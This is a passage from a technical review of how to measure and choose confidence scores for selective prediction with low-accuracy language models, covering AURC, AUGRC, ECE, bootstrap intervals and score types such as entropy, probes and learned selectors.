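| Steps, with the risk of the next threshold that keeps enough answers | 0.440 |

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that drawing the accuracy curve with straight lines or with steps could reverse a comparison. They tested five ways of getting confidence from Qwen3-32B and measured the area under the curve, where higher is better. One method asked for four answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence, which allows very few values and so produces many ties. It came first with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. The probability that the model assigned to its answer rarely produced ties, and scored 0.723 either way.

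They recommend steps, which are right for a system that can only set a threshold. The random-order figure, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses, is right for a system that can also choose at random among tied answers. Straight lines understate selective risk in both cases. As the system adds randomly chosen answers from a group with a higher error rate, selective risk rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so the true curve lies above the straight line.

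Ties can also make a single point on the curve arbitrary. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes by how well they explain a patient's symptoms. The cutoff for its most confident 10% of cases fell within a group of cases with the same score, so accuracy above the cutoff could range from 0% to 4.3%, depending on how the ties were ordered.

AURC also depends on the range of coverages it includes. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tries to reproduce a study that reported AURC without stating whether the area covered the whole curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage. At that study's 63% accuracy, a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 0.08 over the whole curve and about 0.01 over the shorter range. In cross-validation, where researchers train and test on several splits of the data, pooling the predictions can also give a different AURC from averaging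 the AURCs of the splits. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), this happened because each split had its own fitted temperature, so the pooled scores were not on one scale.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers kept divided by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. It equals selective risk times coverage. AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is its average over all coverages, and lower is again better. For right-or-wrong answers it follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

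AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

In the worked example, AUGRC is 0.229 × 0.4 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.055 + 0.18 = 0.235. Random scores would give 0.30 and a perfect ordering 0.18, so the model's scores achieve a little over half of the possible improvement. When the model no longer answers any hard questions correctly, AUGRC worsens to 0.260, even though AUROC improves.

AUGRC is the probability that, of two answers A and B picked at random, A is wrong and ranks above B. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both answers are wrong, or that one is wrong and ranks above a right one, but that probability is twice as large (0.47 in the example). An error in first place counts about twice as much as one in the middle, compared with eleven times as much in AURC.

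Traub and colleagues used both measures to rank 13 scoring methods on six image datasets. The top three methods differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. The researchers repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set to check that the differences were not due to chance in the test data. Jaeger and colleagues had recommended AURC as the main measure in 2022, and three of them later worked with Traub on its replacement.

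The changed rankings show that the choice of measure matters, but not that AUGRC is always better. AUGRC still averages over coverages that the operator will never use, and it gives less weight to low coverage, where a weak model is most likely to operate. For example, the two-value score has an AUGRC of 0.230, better than the original score's 0.235, although it is far worse at 20% coverage. If two scores come from the same model, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC.

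### ECE and the Brier score

Like ECE, the Brier score depends on the scores' numerical values. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subramani and colleagues use four imaginary scores to show what is wrong with ECE, all for a model that is right half of the time:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
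| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 for right answers, 0.25 for wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A random number between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.271 | 0.5 |

The constant has as good an ECE as the perfect score, and random numbers have a better ECE than a score that separates right answers from wrong ones without a mistake. ECE can also be low even when some errors are very confident. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that if at least one of N predictions is wrong, ECE can be below 1/N while a wrong prediction has a confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

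The Brier score puts these four in the right order, but it fails on the worked example, where a useless constant score of 0.40 gets a Brier score of 0.24, better than the raw scores' 0.507. Recalibrating the raw scores lowers their Brier score to 0.170 without changing their order. The Brier score mixes calibration with ranking quality, so a poor value may only mean that the scores need recalibrating.

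Subramani and colleagues propose a measure called EURO. It sets the threshold according to how harmful each of the two kinds of mistake is, then compares the resulting benefit with that of perfect decisions. EURO ranks the four scores correctly and suits an operator who will use the confidence values without adjusting them. However, it can undervalue a score that separates right answers from wrong ones well. If the threshold is 90%, the score in the second row gets 0.9 out of 1 because none of its values reaches the threshold, yet an operator with labelled data would set the threshold at 0.5 and make no mistakes.

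### How uncertain the figures are

All these figures vary with the choice of labelled examples, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. It draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled answers, with replacement, and recalculates the figure. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval. For the worked example, the interval for AUROC would run from about 0.74 to 0.80. With only 100 labelled questions in the same proportions, it would widen to about 0.68 to 0.86.

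An evaluator comparing two scores for the same answers should calculate both on each new sample and take an interval for the difference. Separate intervals for the two scores may overlap even when one score is reliably better, because an unusually easy or hard sample affects both.

If several examples come from the same student, patient or document, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. For example, Jiang and colleagues made Exomiser's ranking more useful by scoring each case by the gap between its two best candidates. The most confident 10% of cases, about 94, had an accuracy of 29.0%. Treating them as independent would give an interval of roughly 21% to 39%. Jiang and colleagues grouped the cases by disease and got a wider interval of 17.7% to 42.7%.

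The bootstrap fails when the kept answers contain no errors. Every new sample then has none either, so the interval has no width. If 20 kept answers are all correct, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

### Which figure to report

Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for developing and comparing methods, and accept selective risk at a fixed coverage for a particular application. The same distinction helps with more specific decisions:

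| Decision | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Whether a score is good enough at a planned coverage | Accuracy of the kept answers at that coverage, and how many there were |
| How much the small model can answer within an error limit | The highest coverage that meets the limit |
| Which of two scores to use with one model | AUROC, and accuracy at the planned coverage |
| Which combination of model and score to use | AUGRC, overall accuracy, and accuracy at the planned coverage |
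| Whether people can read the scores as probabilities | ECE, and accuracy at the planned coverage |

If some errors do much more harm than others, none of these figures is enough. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even when one makes more harmful errors. AURC can even favour the system that does more harm overall. The operator should then also report the average harm per kept answer.

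Every report should include accuracy at the planned coverage because it describes the answers people will receive. The two-value score has better AUROC and AUGRC than the original score, but at 20% coverage, 64 of the 200 accepted answers would be wrong with it, compared with 20 with the original.

An operator who hasn't chosen a coverage can report results at several. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. Those levels suit a fairly accurate classifier, but a model with 40% accuracy can't exceed 50% accuracy at 80% coverage, however good its scores are. Coverages of 10% and 20% are more useful for a model that weak.

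## When a low-accuracy model's confidence is still informative

A model with 40% accuracy may be right 90% of the time on a fifth of its answers, as in the worked example, or it may have no usable group of answers. Which is true depends on four conditions. It must be possible to reach the required accuracy by rejecting answers. The model's chance of being right must vary from one input to another. The score must rise with that chance, especially among the highest scores. The score must also take enough different values to allow a useful threshold.

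### How far rejection has to raise the accuracy

The accuracy of a perfect ordering, described earlier, is a ceiling for every score, because no score can add to the model's right answers. If a model has overall accuracy a and the system keeps a share c of its N answers, then

accuracy of the kept answers ≤ min(1, a / c)

*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) confirms this with simulated predictions. The ceiling also limits coverage. If a model's overall accuracy is a, the system can keep at most a/t of its answers to reach an accuracy of t. For a target of 90%, the system can keep up to 44% of the answers from a model with 40% accuracy, and up to 11% from a model with 10% accuracy.

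Real scores let some wrong answers through, and a second formula gives the number that the system can afford. Let R be the share of the model's right answers that the system keeps, and W the share of its wrong answers that it keeps. The kept answers then include R × aN right ones and W × (1 − a)N wrong ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of being right:

odds among kept answers = a / (1 − a) × R / W

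When accuracy is 40%, the odds that an answer is right are 2 to 3, or 0.667, and when it is 90% they are 9 to 1. To raise accuracy from 40% to 90%, the system has to keep right answers at 13.5 times the rate of wrong ones. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.99 achieves this ratio by keeping 180 of the 400 right answers (45%) and 20 of the 600 wrong ones (3.3%). Going from 90% to 95% takes a ratio of only 2.1, because the odds rise from 9 to 19.

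| Overall accuracy | R/W needed for 80% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 40% | 6 | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 6 | 12.7 |
| 80% | 1 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 90% | already met | 1 | 2.1 |

A score that works for an accurate model may therefore be far too weak for an inaccurate one. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right on 91.7% of Burleigh's marking decisions, needs a ratio of only 1.7 to reach 95% accuracy.

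### A chance of being right that varies

As before, q(x) is the model's chance of being right on input x. The expected accuracy of the answers a system keeps is the average of q over their inputs. If q is 0.4 for every input, expected accuracy is 0.4 whichever answers the system keeps, so no confidence score can improve it.

Even when a model's accuracy varies across questions, rejecting low-confidence answers can't make the rest reliable if the model is often wrong on its best questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 40%. A score that orders the questions perfectly by difficulty has an AUROC of 0.60, but no threshold gives more than 50% accuracy on the accepted answers. Reaching 90% would require a group of questions that the model already gets right 90% of the time.

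Even when q varies a great deal, the best possible score can have an AUROC well below 1. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. Only one response to the hard question is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The score perfectly reflects the questions' difficulty, but its AUROC is 0.9 because it doesn't distinguish correct from wrong responses to the same question.

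Multiple-choice tests produce the same effect through lucky guesses. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 200 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 800. It gets about 200 of the guesses right, so its accuracy is 40%. The best possible score puts the 200 known answers above all the guesses but cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Half of the right answers then beat every wrong answer, and the other half do no better than chance against them:

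AUROC ≤ ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75

If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, the AUROC of its confidence scores is capped at ½(1 + k/a), where a is its overall accuracy. With four options, the cap is 0.5 at 25% accuracy (when the model is only guessing), 0.61 at 30%, and 0.83 at 50%.

The cap limits AUROC more than it limits usefulness. A score that reached 0.75 in this example would let the system keep the 200 known answers with no errors. The score in the worked example has a higher AUROC, 0.77, but gives a 10% error rate at the same coverage.

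The cap also assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model with partial knowledge may rule out two options and guess between the others, and the score can help distinguish these guesses from blind ones. With free-text answers, a blind guess is rarely right, so the cap almost disappears.

That may be one reason some very inaccurate models rank their answers well. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 short factual questions from PopQA. Answering from memory, the models were right only 19% to 27% of the time. Yet a confidence score based on the probabilities for the first word or word fragment of the answer had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the same models were right 52% to 64% of the time, but the AUROC was only 0.73 to 0.79. The two sets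 differ in more than difficulty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much guessing matters.

### A score that rises with that chance, above all at the top

A weak model has to reject most of its answers to reach high accuracy, so the order of its highest scores matters most, and AUROC is a poor guide to that order. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, with the wrong answers' curve centred lower. If the gap between the curves gives an AUROC of 0.77, the same as in the worked example, a model with 40% accuracy can keep only about 2% of its answers at 90% accuracy, compared with 20% in the worked example.

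As a model's accuracy falls, its confidence scores must separate correct answers from wrong ones much more sharply to reach the same accuracy on the answers it keeps. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.895 on PopQA, but only 19% of its answers were correct. For 90% of its kept answers to be correct, it must keep correct answers at about 38 times the rate of wrong ones. If the scores for correct and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, it could keep about 5% of its answers at that accuracy. Scores that separated the two perfectly would let it keep 21%.

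AUROC does give an upper limit on what a threshold can achieve, provided that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The curve of R against W, whose area is the AUROC, then lies on or above the straight lines from (0, 0) to (W, R) and from there to (1, 1). The area under those lines is ½(1 + R − W), so

R − W ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1

If a model is 40% accurate and the answers it keeps must be 90% accurate, the system must keep correct answers at 13.5 times the rate it keeps wrong ones. It can then keep at most 15% of all answers if the confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.66, and at most 5% if the AUROC is 0.55.

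Real scores with similar AUROCs can differ greatly at the top. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, scored each answer option by the total log-probability that a language model gave to its words. On TruthfulQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.659 for Phi-2 and 0.634 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With errors limited to 20%, Phi-2 could answer 12.6% of the questions and Qwen2.5-1.5B only 1.0%. (Phi-2 also made fewer errors at higher coverages, so the order of the scores may not be the whole reason.)

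Models' confidence scores should be compared at equal error limits or equal coverage. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested models that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 3.0% of Kev 4B's were wrong, compared with 10.8% of Solar Decide's, although Solar Decide had the higher AUROC (0.811 against 0.784). But Kev 4B gave such answers to only 199 of the 1,273 questions (16% coverage), while Solar Decide gave them to 1,017 (80%). Because the coverages differ, the error rates do not show which model ranks its top answers better.

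When a model is right less than half the time, rejecting its low-confidence answers can make the remaining answers less accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) defines the margin of an answer as its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. The paper proves that if the margins follow a bell curve, or any of a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy on the accepted answers when overall accuracy is at least 50% and lowers it otherwise. With bell-shaped margins and 40% overall accuracy, the most confident third of the answers would be right 32% of the time, and the most confident 5% only 23% of the time.

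If the curve is smooth, about half of the answers near zero confidence are right. If overall accuracy is 40%, accuracy must then fall below one half at some higher confidence levels. A smooth curve suits a choice between two classes, where zero confidence means a toss-up. With four options, the least confident answers may be right only a quarter of the time, so accuracy can rise with confidence and still average 40%.

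Jones and colleagues found the predicted decline in real data. They trained a classifier to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. The classifier was right less than half the time on its worst combination of hair colour and gender, and its accuracy there fell further as the confidence threshold rose, even though its accuracy over all the photographs improved.

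Whether a low-accuracy model's confidence is informative depends on why the model is often wrong. If it lacks information, its probabilities can be spread over several answers, and a confidence threshold can catch the errors. If it relies on a misleading cue, a stronger cue makes it more confident and more likely to be wrong. TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, can have this effect. When Phalod had TinyLlama-1.1B judge its own answers to those questions, the AUROC was about 0.37, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

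### Enough different values

A threshold can only separate answers that have different scores. If a share s of the answers has the highest score, that share is the smallest group a threshold can keep, and the group's accuracy cannot exceed a/s, where a is the model's overall accuracy. Scores as concentrated as those in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* can easily make a high accuracy target impossible to reach. If a model with 40% accuracy gives 87% of its answers the same top score, no threshold can raise its accuracy above 46%, even if every answer with a lower score is wrong. For 90% accuracy to be possible, the top score must cover no more than 44% of the answers.

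Changing the scale may not help. In that study, asking for one of ten confidence categories instead of a number did not make the scores more useful, and it made the models' answers worse.

Model size may affect how informative confidence values are. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller base models (those not trained to follow instructions) often gave confidence values around 8 or 10, while larger ones gave more varied values.

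The number of distinct confidence values matters less than where they fall. The worked example has only three, which is enough because only the easy questions get the highest value.

### Eleven small models that state their own confidence

Shen tested whether the confidence scores that small language models write meet these conditions. The study covered eleven models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and ran compressed versions on a laptop. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, the grade-school science questions mentioned earlier. In one prompt, Shen asked for the letter of an answer and a whole number for confidence. Shen set aside 200 questions from each set for calibration and tested on the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA.

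In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first letter would have had a perfect score. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing the first letter was right 24.8% of the time.

| Model | Science accuracy | Science ECE | Science AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
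| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
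| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

For the four models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.477 and 0.531, and with test sets of this size, all eight values are within sampling error of 0.5. The highest value for any model was 0.655. High accuracy did not guarantee good ranking, as Gemma3-12B's science results show. (With a 20% limit on errors, Shen's procedure for certifying thresholds approved only three of the 22 combinations of model and task.)

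Three of the models were right on 41% to 43% of the TruthfulQA questions, close to the worked example's 40%. Gemma3-4B had the highest AUROC of the three, at 0.527. By the limit derived above, a model with that accuracy and AUROC could keep less than 3% of its answers if 90% of the kept answers had to be correct.

Guessing explains part of this. Most of the science questions have four options, so the cap on AUROC is about 0.51 for Gemma3-1B, which had 25.5% accuracy, and about 0.53 for Llama3.2-1B. Their actual AUROCs were 0.516 and 0.531. These models had so little knowledge of the answers that no confidence score could have done much better. But the cap for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same questions is about 0.92, and its AUROC was 0.492. It answered two-thirds of the questions correctly, so it must have had some knowledge, but its stated confidence did not reflect it.

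The wording of the prompt also matters more than Shen suggests. With the original prompt, three models had AUROCs of 0.489, 0.519 and 0.629 on TruthfulQA. When Shen reworded the prompt, the AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58. As the paper says, all three were still weak, but two had risen and one had fallen.

### Other scores from the same kinds of models

Shen found that these models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors. The study did not use token probabilities, which a model computes for each word or word fragment before writing it, so the models may still have contained better information about their errors.

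Phalod tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Challenge too, but calculated confidence from token probabilities. The total log-probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.693. A second score, the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, had an AUROC of 0.765 to 0.770, depending on the prompt. Either score would have let the model answer about a quarter of the questions with errors limited to 20%, and just under 10% of the questions with errors limited to 10%.

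The contrast with Shen's 0.492 is large, but the two experiments differ in more than the score. Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability as the model's choice, instead of having the model write an answer. That choice was right only 49.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% in Shen's test. Some of the extra errors may have been easy to detect from the model's confidence, which would raise the AUROC. Phalod also found that TinyLlama-1.1B's confidence scores were of little use on these questions. Its accuracy was 27.9%, and no score had an AUROC above 0.54, which is below the guessing cap of about 0.57.

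Gabriel and Wang made a cleaner comparison by testing several scores on the same questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.632, while the first-token score had 0.887. But for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the two were nearly equal, at 0.774 and 0.772. All three of their models had at least 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models with fewer than 2 billion.

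*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B, a smaller and much less accurate model, was right 15.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.783 for its stated confidence and 0.497 for its token probabilities. The worst failures came when a model spread its probability over several first tokens but still stated high confidence. The token probabilities reflected uncertainty that was missing from the stated confidence, but these ECEs do not prove that token probabilities would have separated right answers from wrong ones well.

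### Small decision models

Yan and Guo report the strongest results for small models. Their Chinese Decision models have 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each model takes a question with a list of candidate answers and returns a probability for each answer, without generating text. Yan and Guo trained the models on 13 million decisions and tested them on about 305,000 that had a single correct answer.

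| | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all decisions | 83.1% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy on the most confident 50% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| ECE | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| E-AURC | 0.0189 | 0.0175 | 0.0148 |
| E-AURC relative to a chance score | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.114 |

These models are small, but their accuracy is not low. A model with 40% accuracy could not match their results however good its confidence score, because at 50% coverage at most 80% of its accepted answers could be right. The specialised training changed the models' answers as well as their scores. Qwen3.5-2B without this training was right on 33% of the general-knowledge decisions, compared with 74% for the trained 2B model.

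The test also mixes easy and hard decisions. The 0.8B model was right on 95% of the yes-or-no questions, which make up 44% of the test, but on only 56% of the questions that asked for a rating. A score based only on question type would give about 93% accuracy at 50% coverage. The model's confidence scores gave 99.3%, so they must have separated right answers from wrong ones within question types. They also ranked answers well within law, a harder subject where the model was right 68% of the time. The AURC there was 0.133, compared with 0.322 for random scores and 0.058 for a perfect ordering.

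The 4B model had the worst ECE but was the best at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Its ranking advantage is modest once E-AURC is divided by its value for a random score, and Yan and Guo trained each model only once. The difference in ECE is also misleading, because the 0.8B model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors partly cancelled when Yan and Guo pooled the subjects. Within individual subjects, the 4B model was better calibrated than the 0.8B model in medicine, law and finance, and worse only on general questions.

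Calibration and ranking diverged more sharply in *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model's probabilities to tell true statements from false ones in eight languages. The score had both its highest ECE (0.158) and its highest AUROC (0.778) in English. In Hindi and Thai, the ECE was only about 0.06, but the AUROC was 0.58 and 0.60.

For a decision model with low accuracy, the best evidence comes from a much smaller test. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave several models descriptions of patients, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was listed in 52 cases, and Microsoft-Decision-1 chose it in 21 of them (40.4%). Its ECE was 0.331, so its probabilities were far from its actual accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.811. Random guessing would have been right only 9.6% of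 the time, so lucky guesses did little to lower the AUROC.

With only 52 cases, a rough 95% interval for that AUROC runs from 0.68 to 0.94. The accuracy of a small group of kept answers is even less certain. Jev, another decision model in the test, was right in half of the cases. It gave 13 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 11 of those (84.6%) were right. The true accuracy for such answers could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 96%.

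## Choosing a score, and improving one that ranks badly

An operator can usually compute several confidence scores for the same answers, and some may rank those answers much better than others, as Gabriel and Wang found on PopQA. The options differ in the access they need, what they cost and how they go wrong:

| Score | How to compute it | Access and extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
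| Top-class probability | Highest probability among the options | Probabilities; no extra cost | Misses a close second option |
| Margin | Highest probability minus the second highest | Probabilities; no extra cost | Ignores the other options |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p over the options or tokens | Probabilities; no extra cost | Low for confident errors |
| Sequence probability | Product of the token probabilities | Token probabilities; no extra cost | Falls as answers get longer |
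| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model for a number | Text only; a few tokens | Most answers get the same high number |
| Agreement among samples | Generate several answers and see how many agree | Text only; one run per sample | High for repeated errors |
| Probe on activations | Train a small classifier on the model's internal values | Model weights and labelled answers; very little computation | Harder to fit when few answers are right |
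| Ensemble | Combine the outputs of several models | Several models; one run each | High for errors that the models share |
| Separate predictor of correctness | Train a model on answers marked right or wrong | Labelled answers; one more run | May work less well on new kinds of question |

Scores that need only one run of the model are worth trying first. The operator can compare them all on one labelled sample but should check the best one on newly labelled examples, because the top result among many scores is partly due to luck. With 80 right and 120 wrong answers, a useless score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04. The highest AUROC among nine unrelated useless scores would then be about 0.56 on average.

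### Top-class probability, margin and entropy

When a model chooses between two options, these three scores always rank its answers in the same order. With more options, the rankings can differ. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of another question 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18. The top-class probability ranks the first question as more confident. So does entropy, which is lower when the model is more confident, and is 0.79 for the first question and 1.29 for the second. But the margin ranks the second question as more confident, because it is 0.02 for the first and 0.26 for the second.

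The margin is likely to work better if most errors are mix-ups between two similar options, and entropy if the model spreads its probability widely when it is wrong. None of the three scores can catch an error when the model puts almost all its probability on one wrong option.

### Length bias in generated text

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Every extra token lowers the product, so long answers score badly even when the model is fairly sure of each token. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, call this length bias. The obvious correction is to average over the tokens (here with a geometric mean), but that has a problem of its own:

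| Answer | Product | Average per token | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, each at 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens, each at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 tokens, 19 at 0.99 and one at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The product ranks the short answer first, although its tokens have lower probabilities than those in the second answer. The average fixes that but ranks the third answer above the short one. If the third answer's token at 0.30 is the year of a battle, the answer is probably wrong, but the other 19 tokens keep its average high. The lowest token probability gives this answer a low score, but it does the same to answers where two wordings were equally good. Gupta and colleagues train a rule to combine quantiles of the token scores, which lie between these extremes.

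Length can also be informative. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, gave Qwen3-14B 500 grade-school maths problems, of which it solved 84.4%. Its wrong solutions tended to be longer, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.724 for token entropy. Keeping the shortest half of the solutions gave 96.0% accuracy, while keeping the half with the lowest entropy gave 93.2%. On such a task, correcting for length may remove the best signal, so it makes sense to test length as a score on its own.

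### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model gives the same answer every time, that answer may be more likely to be right. Semantic entropy measures this consistency by generating several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a probe on four small models. The probe is a logistic regression on the model's internal values after it has read the question, and it predicts whether the answer will be right. On TriviaQA, the better score depended on the model:

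| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Many of Qwen3 4B's answers, including many wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of zero. A threshold can't separate these tied answers, so the selective risk can't fall below their error rate unless answers with higher entropy are more accurate. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 180 of the 600 are wrong. The strictest threshold still leaves a 30% error rate. A probe might divide the 600 into 400 answers with 40 errors and 200 answers with 140 errors. Keeping only the 400 gives a 10% error rate, which no entropy threshold could achieve.

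Phillips and colleagues therefore combined the two scores in a logistic regression. Unlike recalibrating a single score, this can change how the answers rank, because two answers with the same entropy can have different probe values. Averaged over the four models, the combination usually beat entropy alone on both AUROC and E-AURC. The improvement mattered most when the error limit was strict. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy scores could not get the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly every answer, while the combination could.

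The main exception was a set of medical questions, the hardest of the three sets, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its error limits. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model has low accuracy, which is a problem because those models most need help. The probe's score also depends only on the question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same score.

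Sampling can easily cost more than it saves. If the large model costs ten times as much per token as the small one, as in one of Burleigh's pairs, generating ten extra answers to every question with the small model would cost about as much as sending every question to the large one. Sampling makes more sense when deferred questions would go to a person, or when a cheaper score has already been used to accept most of the answers.

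Comparing different models' outputs can catch some errors that one model repeats. In *Training-Free Semantic Deferrals for Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith found that agreement in meaning between several models' outputs guided deferral better than token-level confidence in tests on translation, summarisation, question answering and reading comprehension. The method needs no training. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments showed a similar advantage for ensembles of image classifiers, but averaging five networks takes five runs per image.

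### Probes on internal activations

A probe can find information that is missing from the final probabilities. Eusebi and colleagues built one from the changes each layer makes to the model's internal state. Its features include the size of each change, whether it points in the same direction as the previous change, and whether it opposes the final result. A sparse logistic regression combines these features with the top-class probability.

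The probe had a lower AURC than the top-class probability in 41 of 45 comparisons, which covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. (A useless score would have an AURC of about 0.5 if the model were wrong half the time.) On CosmosQA, a reading test where the top-class probability already worked well, AURC fell only from 0.077 to 0.068.

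The top-class probability needs no labels, while the probe used 8,000 labelled questions from each set for fitting and tuning. With only a few hundred labels, the gain will probably be smaller, and a probe with many features may do worse than the top-class probability.

### A learned selector against a recalibrated score

An operator with labelled answers can either recalibrate the existing score or train a new one. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B's answers to factual questions. They got the original score by asking the model whether its own answer was correct, as Phalod did for one score, and recalibrated it with Platt scaling.

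For the new score, they collected 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and marked each answer right or wrong. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, using a small set of added weights, to predict those marks from the question and answer. This copy is a separate selector, so the original model's answers don't change.

On new TriviaQA questions, the selector had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the original score. Recalibrating the original score did not change its AUROC, even when Terven and colleagues used the selector's 8,000 labels. The selector's gain therefore came from using the labels to learn new features of the questions and answers, not simply from having more labels.

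The selector also gave better results at fixed thresholds. With a minimum estimated probability of 0.65, both methods kept about 40% of answers, but the error rate among those kept was 23.0% for the recalibrated score and 16.2% for the selector. At 0.85, the recalibrated score kept only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector kept 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

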